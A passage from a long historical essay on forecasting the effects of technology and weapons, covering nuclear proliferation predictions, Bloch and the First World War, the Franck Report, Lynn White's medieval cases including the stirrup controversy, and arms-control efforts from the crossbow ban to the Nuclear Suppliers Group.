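| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

McNamara thought eight countries could build a bomb within ten years, but only China and Israel did. Optimistic forecasts were unreliable too. In 1962 Beaton and his colleague John Maddox named India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as countries that could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and expected this restraint to last. They were right about Sweden and Canada but wrong about India and Israel.

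Yusuf argues that forecasters paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which wanted one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. But Beaton and Maddox estimated that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not done so. McNamara's memorandum did rate the motivation of each of its eight countries. It rated only China and Israel above "moderate", and they were the only two that had the bomb within ten years. When Kennedy spoke to the press, he left out these ratings and used the less accurate part of the memorandum.

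American analysts also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it intended to build. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it deployed four. Meanwhile, the Americans consistently underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles.

Forecasters were no better at predicting dates. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most probable date. In China's case, more information made the forecast worse. In 1960, US intelligence agencies estimated that China could test a device between 1962 and 1964. In 1962, after learning that Soviet help was declining, they decided that the test might come several years after 1963. China tested its first device in October 1964, using uranium instead of the plutonium the agencies had expected.

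Even in hindsight, it can be hard to say when a country acquired nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, argue that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that scholars seldom check whether their findings hold when they use different dates. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only in 1998. A forecast that India would have the bomb by 1980 is therefore correct only if the 1974 explosion counts. Montgomery and Sagan also think that studies of proliferation neglect motives such as prestige and the power of bureaucracies, which are harder to measure than reactors.

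### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, made to explain why he kept working for a ban on nuclear tests. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. If such efforts limited the number of nuclear states, his warning was useful.

Some evidence supports this. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after it adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s. Sanctions usually failed once imposed, which Miller explains by arguing that the threat had already deterred all but the most determined governments. From case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, he argues that a credible threat can halt even a programme already under way. Only India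 built an arsenal in response to China's nuclear test. Miller credits the other countries' restraint largely to American officials, who saw the danger of a chain reaction and worked to prevent it.

American promises to defend allies may better explain why so few countries had built nuclear bombs by 1975 than the sanctions of the late 1970s, which came too late to have had an effect. In a 1960 estimate, intelligence analysts predicted that European countries would probably do without their own bombs as long as they trusted those promises. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) gives credit to the promises, the treaties and the penalties together. The effects of American promises and sanctions are difficult to separate because many of the countries that depended on American protection were also the most exposed to American sanctions.

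A warning can have helped prevent a country from getting the bomb only if that country wanted it and then gave up pursuing it, as Taiwan did. Canada could have built the bomb early but had little wish to, so naming it as a likely nuclear power was just a mistake. Beaton's 1966 list included Austria, Finland, Greece and Mexico, and it would take strong evidence to show that diplomacy stopped all of them. Prevention probably explains part of the gap between Kennedy's forecasts and the actual number of nuclear powers, but forecasters made the gap much larger by treating every industrial country as a candidate.

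Warnings can also do harm. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and officials came to share one picture of the nuclear past and future, which limited the policies they could imagine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that talk of inevitable proliferation could bring it about by giving governments an excuse. In a 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog for specialists, a contributor notes that experts have predicted proliferation cascades for years and that the worst cases "have yet to unfold", and admits to having sometimes joined in.

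### Bloch and the next war

The National Academies, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), argue that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. A forecast can also be accurate and change very little. One example is the six-volume study of future war that Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, published in 1898. Bloch concluded that soldiers could no longer cross open ground against the new magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing guns, so armies would dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told an English interviewer. He expected long, indecisive battles, with the cost ruining the economies behind the lines until hunger and revolution ended the war.

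Bloch's forecast closely matched what happened on the Western Front and to Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. He started from facts that any general staff could have looked up, and worked out how new weapons would affect armies and how those effects would then change whole societies.

But he underestimated how long governments could borrow, ration and conscript before their countries collapsed. He thought that Russia, which grew its own food, would hold out better than the industrial states, but it was the first great power to collapse. He also did not foresee the tank. More broadly, he concluded that a great war had become "impossible", meaning that it could no longer achieve anything and would be suicide for whoever tried it. Readers could easily take this to mean that no government would start one.

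Governments paid some attention to Bloch. Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference at The Hague in 1899, and Bloch went there to lobby the delegates. They set up a court of arbitration and banned a few weapons, but did not limit armies, because no power wanted to disarm while its rivals stayed armed. Many officers also believed they had better evidence than Bloch did. In 1904 and 1905 Japanese infantry captured Russian trenches defended by machine guns, with terrible losses, and European observers often concluded that brave enough troops could still attack successfully.

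Others accepted half of Bloch's argument but drew the opposite lesson. Alfred von Schlieffen, the former chief of the German General Staff, wrote in 1909 that a modern economy could not survive a long war. He therefore wanted a rapid victory, which required an immediate and enormous attack. Plans of this kind, made partly to avoid the ruinous stalemate that Bloch had forecast, helped to bring it about.

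### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the atomic bomb project, chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, or by buying up the world's uranium. They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after America first revealed the bomb. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level with the United States. They thought dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would start the race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, so they proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island.

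The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Chicago scientists' forecast was much more accurate than the CIA's. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who thought the Russians might take 20 years, was even further off. The scientists were partly lucky, because their report assumed that Soviet scientists would repeat the American work themselves, when in fact spies had supplied the American design. The second forecast was less accurate. Soviet scientists had roughly caught up in hydrogen bomb design by 1955, but the Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in numbers until the 1970s. The scientists also feared that a country falling behind would be tempted to strike first without warning, but so far no country has launched such an attack.

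Nobody can check the claim that a demonstration would have made agreement easier. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and the Soviet Union had already started its own. By the report's own reasoning, a demonstration would have started the arms race as surely as an attack.

The report had little chance of changing the decision. Franck took it to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, and it probably never reached President Truman. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the report did not consider the lives that a quick end to the war might save. Days later he and three other leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The officials had a war to end that summer, and the report was about dangers several years away, which is close to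 what Merton meant by the imperious immediacy of interest. Stimson took those dangers seriously and in September 1945 urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb. In June 1946 the United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused.

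## Why are effects harder to foresee than devices?

The Chicago scientists predicted when the Soviet Union would have a bomb more accurately than they predicted how countries would behave once several had one. The American forecasters Wise studied were also better at predicting devices than the effects of those devices on society.

In December 1973, soon after Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely impact of new technology, Lynn White Jr. gave an address to fellow historians, published as *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974). He took a series of medieval inventions and considered what a well-informed person at the time could have predicted about each. He chose them to illustrate different kinds of difficulty, so they show several ways good reasoning can go wrong, but not how often forecasters fail.

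### The cannon and the trebuchet

The trebuchet was a siege engine with a pivoting beam, a heavy counterweight at one end and a sling at the other. It could hit the same spot on a wall repeatedly if the stones weighed the same. In 1244 one helped take the fortress of Montségur in southern France by throwing nearly three tonnes of stone a day for weeks, one 40-kilogram stone every twenty minutes, day and night.

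Florence was buying cannon by 1326. These early guns were expensive, slow to load and hard to aim. Gunpowder separated into its ingredients on the road, so gunners had to remix it just before using it, which was dangerous in battle. White thought that anyone assessing cannon rationally in 1326, or for a hundred years afterwards, would have concluded, "Stick to the trebuchet." But by 1400 European armies had practically abandoned the trebuchet. In the early fifteenth century, the writer Christine de Pisan listed what a great siege required, including 128 cannon and only eight trebuchets.

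White's explanation was that rulers probably liked the cannon's roar and flash, and that its extravagance made it a status symbol, but he gave no direct evidence. Many of the 128 cannon may have been small guns that did a different job from a trebuchet, in which case comparing the two as wall-breakers misses part of the cannon's appeal. Gans (2012), in *The Medieval Horse Harness*, also credits the historian Bert Hall with showing that firearms spread slowly for technological reasons, not political or economic ones. If armies adopted guns roughly as fast as the guns improved, vanity explains less of their adoption.

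On White's account, the assessor of 1326 would have correctly ranked the trebuchet above the cannon but wrongly predicted which one armies would use. Cost and accuracy show what a ruler ought to buy, but he may want something else. Test firings also could not have revealed that if every ruler had followed the advice to keep the trebuchet, there might have been nobody to pay for improving the cannon. Cannon became good because metal founders, powder-makers and gunners spent generations improving them while rulers kept buying bad ones.

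### Archers who stopped practising

Edward I of England judged the longbow correctly. He had faced it in Wales in the late thirteenth century and saw that a skilled archer could shoot several times while a man with an equally powerful crossbow reloaded. Armies that used his tactics were almost invincible until near the end of the Hundred Years' War.

But the longbow needed men who had practised for years. In 1365 Edward III ordered his sheriffs to suppress football, handball, hockey, cockfighting "and other vain games of no value", so that ordinary Englishmen would spend their Sundays and holidays shooting. The government added tennis and dice to the list in 1388, and similar laws followed into the sixteenth century. In 1595 Elizabeth I's army officially gave up the longbow for the musket. White considered the bow still the better weapon technically, but less well-trained soldiers could use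 a musket. (A heavy musket could also pierce armour that stopped an arrow, so the bow's superiority is debatable.)

White traced the shortage of archers partly to farmers ploughing with horses instead of oxen. Horses walk faster, so these farmers spent half as long getting to and from their fields. They could leave small hamlets, where archery was one of the few pastimes, for larger villages with taverns and enough people for team games. When the population shrank in the later fourteenth century, farmers also abandoned poor land and the hamlets on it. White admitted that nobody knew for certain why archery declined.

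The decline was also very slow. English archers won at Agincourt 50 years after Edward III's order, and Edward I's judgement of the longbow held for about three centuries, so it was hardly a failure of foresight. But the weapon's value came to depend on whether villagers spent their Sundays practising archery, which nobody could have learned by examining a bow.

### Spectacles and the plague

Somebody in the area of Pisa and Lucca invented spectacles in the 1280s. White argued that any contemporary who thought about it could have predicted that younger men would resent waiting longer for promotion, because spectacles would let older lawyers, teachers, merchants and officials keep reading and stay in their jobs. But life expectancy seems to have fallen in the early fourteenth century, even before the Black Death arrived in the 1340s, and deaths opened up posts faster than older men's longer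 careers could keep them filled.

The prediction may nevertheless have been right about what spectacles did. Suppose a city has 100 senior posts (the numbers are invented).

| | Average years in post | Vacancies a year |
|---|---|---|
| No spectacles, no plague | 20 | 5 |
| Spectacles only | 25 | 4 |
| Plague only | 10 | 10 |
| Spectacles and plague | 12.5 | 8 |

Without spectacles, vacancies would have risen from five a year to ten. They rose only to eight, so spectacles did slow promotion, as the forecaster had predicted. A chronicler would see only the rise and decide that the forecaster had been wrong. By Merton's strict definition, the delay was a consequence of spectacles, even though people were promoted sooner than before.

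White inferred this effect without citing records of actual careers, so spectacles may never have held anyone back. In any case, people who forecast an effect usually assume that everything else will stay much the same, and over a generation it seldom does.

### From the spinning wheel to the printed book

White's longest chain of effects began when the spinning wheel reached Europe in the thirteenth century.

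1. The wheel made thread cheaper, which made plain linen cheaper.
2. People bought more linen shirts, underwear, sheets and towels.
3. Worn-out linen became rags, the best raw material for paper, so paper-makers could produce more and charge less.
4. Paper replaced parchment in most books. A large parchment Bible had taken the skins of 200 to 300 sheep or calves.
5. With the material so cheap, the scribe's wages became by far the largest cost of a book. This gave people a reason to look for a mechanical way of writing, and in the fifteenth century Gutenberg found one.

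White thought a good cloth merchant could have foreseen the second step, and a careful analyst could have foreseen the growth of paper-making. He doubted that even the sharpest analyst could have foreseen anything further for about three generations.

Effects are harder to foresee partly because the uncertainty of each step compounds. If a forecaster thinks each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five will happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The forecaster also has to think of those steps in the first place, which is hard because cheap linen could have led to many other things.

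The link between the spinning wheel and printing is less secure than White suggested by calling the wheel the "presupposition" of Gutenberg's achievement. His only price comparison is from Bologna in 1280, when paper was already six times cheaper than parchment. The wheel was still fairly new in Europe, so something else probably accounted for much of the price difference. White thought paper probably kept getting cheaper but said he had no proof. The Chinese, who did not depend on linen rags, were printing on paper by the ninth century, well before their earliest known picture of a spinning wheel, from about 1035.

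A forecaster who correctly predicted every effect of printing in Germany would still have been wrong about Istanbul. Jewish, Greek, Armenian and Maronite subjects of Muslim rulers ran printing presses, but for centuries there was no comparable printing in Turkish, Persian or Arabic. The same states readily adopted cannon, so they were not hostile to European inventions in general. White suspected that their leaders felt cheap books would undermine the elite, but noted that nobody had yet studied what Muslims said to one another about printing.

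White argued that even a committee with perfect foresight would have failed to assess brandy, because people today know its effects and still cannot agree on whether they are good or bad on balance. Distillers at Salerno first made brandy in the twelfth century as a medicine. By the fifteenth century it was cheap enough to be a public nuisance, and Frankfurt issued five decrees against drunkenness between 1361 and 1487, with little success. White concluded that assessors should give at least as much weight to what they cannot measure as to what they can.

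### Why inventors misjudge uses

A device affects society through how people use it, and even inventors are often wrong about what those uses will be. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places that wires could not reach, such as ships, and did not think of broadcasting. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing. The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected these and many similar cases in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) and looked for reasons why uses are hard to predict.

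New devices are usually crude at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and used 18,000 vacuum tubes. Before 1950 most people who thought about it expected a few computers to meet the whole world's needs. That was nearly right for machines like ENIAC, but they failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Even experts can fail to foresee how much a device itself will improve. In 1940 a committee of America's National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

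A device's usefulness may also depend on another device that does not yet exist. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never mattered to communications. This was reasonable at the time, because the glass fibres of the early 1960s were not good enough to carry telephone calls. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. Factory owners likewise had to redesign their buildings to get the most out of electric power, so some 40 years passed between the first dynamos of the early 1880s and a significant rise in measured productivity.

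People tend to think of a new device as a supplement to an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they saw railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was too difficult for a waterway. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Inventors also often try to solve one narrow problem. The builders of the first steam engines wanted to pump water out of mines and had no reason to think about ships.

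Rosenberg called his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately picked inventions that became very important. Anyone who studies only great successes will find that people underestimated them. The forecasters of 1967 who expected human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives overestimated what technology would do. In a published comment on Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out that people had imagined many futures, including routine space travel, but mostly the wrong ones.

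Some people did foresee a device's effects correctly. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, understood radio equipment far less well than Marconi did, but he foresaw that radio would bring music and news into every home, and he later built a company on the idea. In such cases, nobody has a reliable way to tell beforehand which forecast is correct.

### Old weapons in new hands

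Rosenberg mentions surveys in which companies devoted around 80 per cent of their research spending to existing products. In *From innovation to use*, the historian David Edgerton (1999) argues that other historians have nevertheless concentrated on innovation and confused it with technology as a whole. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, a review of a later book by Edgerton, Shapin summarises the conclusion that the newest technologies are rarely the most significant.

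Small arms are a good example of a technology whose effects were hard to foresee. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at about the same time as it began mass-producing the AK-47. Fields of scholarship grew up around nuclear weapons, while scholars more or less assumed that small arms would change little, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Armed for a Fight*. The rifle has since killed far more people than atomic bombs have. The New York Review of Books cites a United Nations calculation that small arms were the main weapons in 46 of the 49 major conflicts of the 1990s. The German V-2 rocket, one of the most advanced weapons of its time, killed more slave labourers than enemy civilians, according to a review in Strange Horizons.

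The number of people who use a weapon or die from it does not measure its consequences. Many of the killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes that cost less than a dollar, and without machetes they would probably have used other weapons. Nuclear weapons may have had their largest effect by discouraging wars, and a count of deaths would not show that effect.

Edgerton's argument is more useful as a warning that forecasters who look only for new inventions will miss the effects of familiar weapons spreading to many more people. Those effects can be as large as the effects of a new invention. The musket was about three centuries old in Europe when it transformed warfare in New Zealand.

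### Did the stirrup create feudalism?

All these cases depend on historians knowing what caused what, and White's best-known claim shows how uncertain that can be. In his 1962 book *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, he argued that the stirrup led to feudalism, a term many historians now use only reluctantly for a system in which a lord granted land to a warrior in return for loyalty and military service, usually on horseback.

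He argued that stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany, in the early eighth century. Stirrups braced a rider so firmly that he could tuck a lance under his arm and strike with the full force of a galloping horse. In his account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage and wanted many more horsemen. Horses and armour were expensive, so Martel seized land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback.

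An older theory held that Martel got the idea from fighting Muslim cavalry at the battle of Poitiers (or Tours) in 732. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, explains that White found Martel had begun taking Church land before the battle. This left White with what he called "an extraordinary drama which lacks motivation", and he proposed the stirrup as the motive. He was largely arguing by elimination, which works only if the list of possible motives is complete.

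Critics attacked the stirrup thesis from 1963, and in 1970 the historians Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published evidence that largely refuted it, according to Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. One problem was that the dates were wrong. Hemming's *The Technological Advantages of the Stirrup* reports little evidence of stirrups in western or central Europe until well into the ninth century, and says they took about 200 years to become widespread among the peoples who adopted them early. Arab sources report that Martel's men fought on foot at Tours, according to Walton's *Stirrup Thesis* (2022). The Bayeux Tapestry, from around 1080, still shows Norman horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing downwards with them, as well as tucking them under the arm. The fully developed charge emerged only around 1100, more than 350 years after Martel.

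The stirrup was also less necessary than White believed. The archaeologist Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle with four horns to hold the rider in place, and the horsewoman and historian Ann Hyland tested it on her own horse. She could fight securely without stirrups, even with a heavy lance. In 2016 three researchers measured the force of a lance blow and found that stirrups increased it by less than 30 per cent, whereas later saddles and lance rests doubled it. Walton argues that if the smaller gain caused a social revolution, the larger one should have caused another.

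Walton's argument holds only if equal improvements have equal effects. Lance rests reached a society that already had knights, so there may have been little for them to change. Tests of force may also not measure the stirrup's main benefit. Hemming mentions the historian Pamela Crossley's view that stirrups let less accomplished riders serve as cavalry, much as the musket let less practised men replace archers.

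The causation could even run the other way. Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, suggests that a ruler who already relied on a small band of strong men would give them the best equipment for fighting individually. Walton cites the historian Stephen Morillo's argument that cavalry rose because rulers could not recruit and train good infantry. Sloan adds that other peoples had armoured cavalry long before they had stirrups, and that the Byzantines and Arabs later had both without becoming feudal. The stirrup alone therefore cannot have been enough to produce feudalism.

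### Opening a door

Roland, a military historian, thinks critics were wrong to call White a technological determinist. White had described the stirrup as a catalyst that could produce feudalism only in a society with the right conditions. He also wrote that an invention "merely opens a door" and forces nobody to go through it. Walton replies that White elsewhere called some results inevitable. Roland adds that people decide twice, first when somebody invents or introduces a device, and again when others choose whether to use it. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States developed long-range bombers, while the main powers of continental Europe concentrated on fighters.

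This answers the charge of determinism but not the objection about dates. If few Franks had stirrups in the 730s, the stirrup could not have been even a catalyst for what Martel did.

The image of the door also makes refusal sound easier than it often is, because people's freedom to refuse a device depends largely on who has already adopted it. By Roland's own account, states in the ancient Near East either adopted the chariot or stopped competing in wars. The Māori tribes who lived near Ngāpuhi in the 1820s risked being killed or enslaved if they refused muskets.

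The idea is a rather weak guide to the future. It fits a society that adopts a device, rejects it or adopts it centuries late, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict which will happen. It does suggest what to investigate: who would gain from introducing the device, who could afford it, and what would happen to those who refused.

### If historians cannot agree

A forecast about a device is fairly easy to score, because people either build the device or they don't. Scoring a forecast about an effect also requires deciding what caused it. Suppose a Frankish monk had written in 730 that stirrups would one day make armoured horsemen the masters of Europe. Armoured horsemen did become very powerful. Someone who accepts White's thesis that stirrups caused this would say the monk had foreseen it. Bachrach, who rejected that thesis, would presumably have said the monk was lucky.

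Historians of the stirrup know how events turned out, yet they have been arguing about the origins of feudalism for well over a century. A forecaster has to choose between the same kinds of causal theory without knowing the outcome, and should be no more confident than the historians. The chariot is a similar case. Roland writes that the Egyptians and Hittites brought an estimated 5,000 chariots to the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, and that within a century the chariot had lost its dominance. He lists iron weapons, new infantry tactics, the cost of the arms race and a wave of invasions as possible reasons, but nobody knows which is correct.

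Some of this uncertainty arises because evidence from such remote periods is thin. Historians can do much better when the records are good and the effect is quick. The *Evening Post* could predict the Atlantic cable's effect on prices in 1866, and an economist could confirm it for cotton 150 years later. Nobody can do the same for an effect that works through landholding, status and several generations of politics. Hemming similarly points out that a rider on a reconstructed saddle could settle whether horsemen needed stirrups to stay on, but no experiment can show where feudal society came from.

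Doubtful history can also lead to bad forecasts. Hemming quotes a 2021 textbook that still credits the stirrup with a shift from infantry to cavalry and a new class of full-time fighters, a claim most specialists reject. A reader who took this as a precedent would expect a simple device to reorganise a society within a generation or two.

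## Have bans and supplier restrictions worked?

Governments have often seen some of a weapon's effects before they try to limit it, so they don't always have to predict them. They can promise one another not to use the weapon, or the countries that make it can agree not to sell it. The medieval Church tried to ban the crossbow, and modern governments have tried to limit rifles in Africa, poison gas and nuclear technology. These attempts differed in who could supply the weapon, how hard it was to make, whether others could see cheating, and what users gave up by complying.

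### The crossbow

In the later eleventh century, craftsmen in western Europe began making a more powerful crossbow, presumably with a firmer trigger. According to White's *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, no other weapon that one man could carry hit as hard or shot as far until the English longbow appeared two centuries later. Its bolts made terrible wounds, and in 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow at the Second Lateran Council, except for use against infidels.

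A church council banned the use of crossbows and ordinary bows against Christians, but White called the ban unenforceable because in battle "every foe seemed at least a crypto-infidel". Marek (2023), in *Prohibition of the Use of a Bow and Crossbow*, writes that church lawyers and theologians held that the ban did not apply in a just war. Few rulers thought their own wars unjust. Marek concludes that the council mainly wanted to limit war itself, but the ban seems to have had little effect on armies. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen, and a crossbow bolt killed him at a siege in France in 1199.

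The Church's ban on crossbows failed even though violations were easy to see on the battlefield. The Church could excommunicate offenders but not disarm them. Bowyers and smiths in any sizeable town could make the weapon, and a commander who obeyed the ban gave up some of his best troops with no assurance that his enemy would do the same.

### The Brussels Act of 1890

Whereas Samuel Marsden's ban on selling muskets bound only his own missionaries, the Brussels Act bound most of the countries that exported guns to Africa. Seventeen governments signed it on 2 July 1890, after a conference on the African slave trade. Article VIII, which The London Gazette printed in English in 1892, blamed firearms for a "pernicious and preponderating part" in slaving and in wars between Africans. It prohibited imports of guns and ammunition from the Sahara to roughly the Limpopo river, except under these rules:

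- Importers had to leave all guns in a state-controlled warehouse, and could withdraw them only with official permission.
- Officials had to refuse permission for rifles, breech-loaders, magazine guns and their ammunition.
- They could make exceptions for travellers whose governments certified that a gun was for self-defence, and for people who could guarantee not to pass it on. Each such gun got a stamp, and its owner a five-year licence.
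- Flintlocks and ordinary powder could go into private warehouses at the ports, under looser rules.

The treaty still let governments arm their own forces. Its leniency towards flintlocks is odd for a treaty against slaving, because slave raiders had managed with flintlocks for two centuries. Modern rifles were the guns most dangerous to European troops.

Other parts of the Act also suggest that colonial control was one of its aims. Article I of the *General Act* (U.S. Statutes at Large) lists seven ways to fight the slave trade, with restricting guns last. The others are colonial administration, occupied stations, roads and railways, steamboats with fortified posts, telegraph lines, and mobile columns of troops. Some of these could help suppress slaving (railways, for example, would replace human porters), but together they describe how to occupy a territory. The Sultan of Zanzibar was a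 signatory, but the two men who signed for him were also the delegates of Britain and Germany.

Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, traces the Brussels Act's arms controls to a naval blockade of the East African coast in 1888 and 1889. The German government, which wanted both trade and security, drafted the controls that the Brussels conference largely adopted. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, wanted to stop Arabs in East Africa from arming against Europeans. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 had divided Africa politically and that the Brussels Act supplied the legal justification. Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, accepts that the Act had a humanitarian side but argues that humanitarian arms control can be perfectly compatible with racism and imperial violence.

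Evasion of the controls was most visible around the Red Sea. Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*, a volume of British official correspondence, records a meeting at the French port of Jibuti in about 1906. A French official, Dr Ormières, said that he had no force to apply strict rules and that smugglers no doubt evaded the law. The British visitor concluded that the French were making no real effort. Large shipments arrived addressed to Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia, and nobody could tell where they really went. An earlier letter in the file includes a complaint that the French took all the profit from this trade while Britain would probably suffer most of the consequences.

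Menelik could also get guns legally. Italy, which claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia, had sponsored its accession to the Act, and Salisbury confirmed in 1890 that accession entitled Ethiopian authorities to receive arms. In March 1896 Menelik's army, which had plenty of modern rifles, destroyed an Italian army at Adwa.

In December 1906, Britain, France and Italy signed an agreement to press the Ethiopian emperor to stop the arms trade and to prevent smuggling by dhow, but each kept its own rules about boarding ships (Qatar Digital Library, *File 869/1904 Pt 3 'Arms traffic'*). Elsewhere, the exemption for old-fashioned guns became a problem. A later protocol in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1908) suspended sales of all firearms to "natives" in one zone for four years.

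Despite these leaks, governments implemented the Act more extensively than historians have recognised, according to Cooper, and it lasted until the end of the First World War. In some places it made little difference to buyers. People around the Congo estuary preferred flintlocks anyway, partly because local smiths could repair them and the caps that newer guns needed were often scarce. How far the Act reduced slaving is hard to tell, because European armies were conquering the same territories at the same time. It probably did more to keep modern rifles from Africans who might resist conquest, and who had no say in the Act, than to reduce slaving.

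### Poison gas

A declaration from the Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", a weapon that no army yet had. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, refused to agree to it. He argued that nobody had shown gas to be crueller than a torpedo, which could drown hundreds of sailors at night. The ban covered only wars between the parties, and lapsed if a country outside the declaration joined the war.

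Germany and France both promised in the 1899 Hague declaration not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration did not apply because a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain released chlorine too in September, and by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited. Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers during the war.

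No outside supplier could have prevented the chlorine attack at Ypres, because chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical and the main combatants had their own chemical industries. As with the crossbow, everyone could see the violation, but only after the attack. The generals at Ypres also wanted to end the stalemate that Bloch had predicted, and obeying the declaration would have meant giving up a weapon that might do so.

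Governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that this limited the ban to use, which other countries could observe most easily. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which turned the protocol into a promise not to be the first to use gas.

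Italy had ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. In the Second World War, the main European armies had large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another in battle, though Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its camps. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the protocol to restrain the armies, because Italy and Japan had used gas against opponents who had little ability to retaliate.

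In the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. It had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies as ordinary industrial goods. In 1985, a group of exporting countries met at Australia's invitation and began to coordinate their controls on such sales.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession and requiring inspections of chemical plants. Companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe report that the companies pressed for limits on the inspections. The parties have since destroyed all the stocks they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States finished last, in July 2023.

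A few governments have nevertheless cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Water companies need chlorine, so the convention bans only its use as a weapon, not its production.

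### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Under this policy, known as Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to friendly countries. Other suppliers did the same, and together they reached dozens of countries. In return, recipients usually promised not to use what they received for weapons.

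American officials did not intend civilian nuclear technology to spread the ability to make weapons, but they saw almost at once that it could. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a plant that reprocesses used fuel can extract plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe quote an official who warned in 1955 that many countries would be able to make large amounts of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large reactors and processing facilities would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

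Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it and trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. India called the explosion peaceful, so it could claim to have kept its promise.

The next year seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed on a list of equipment that they would export only if the buyer accepted inspection, and promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France withdrew from a similar contract with Pakistan two years later.

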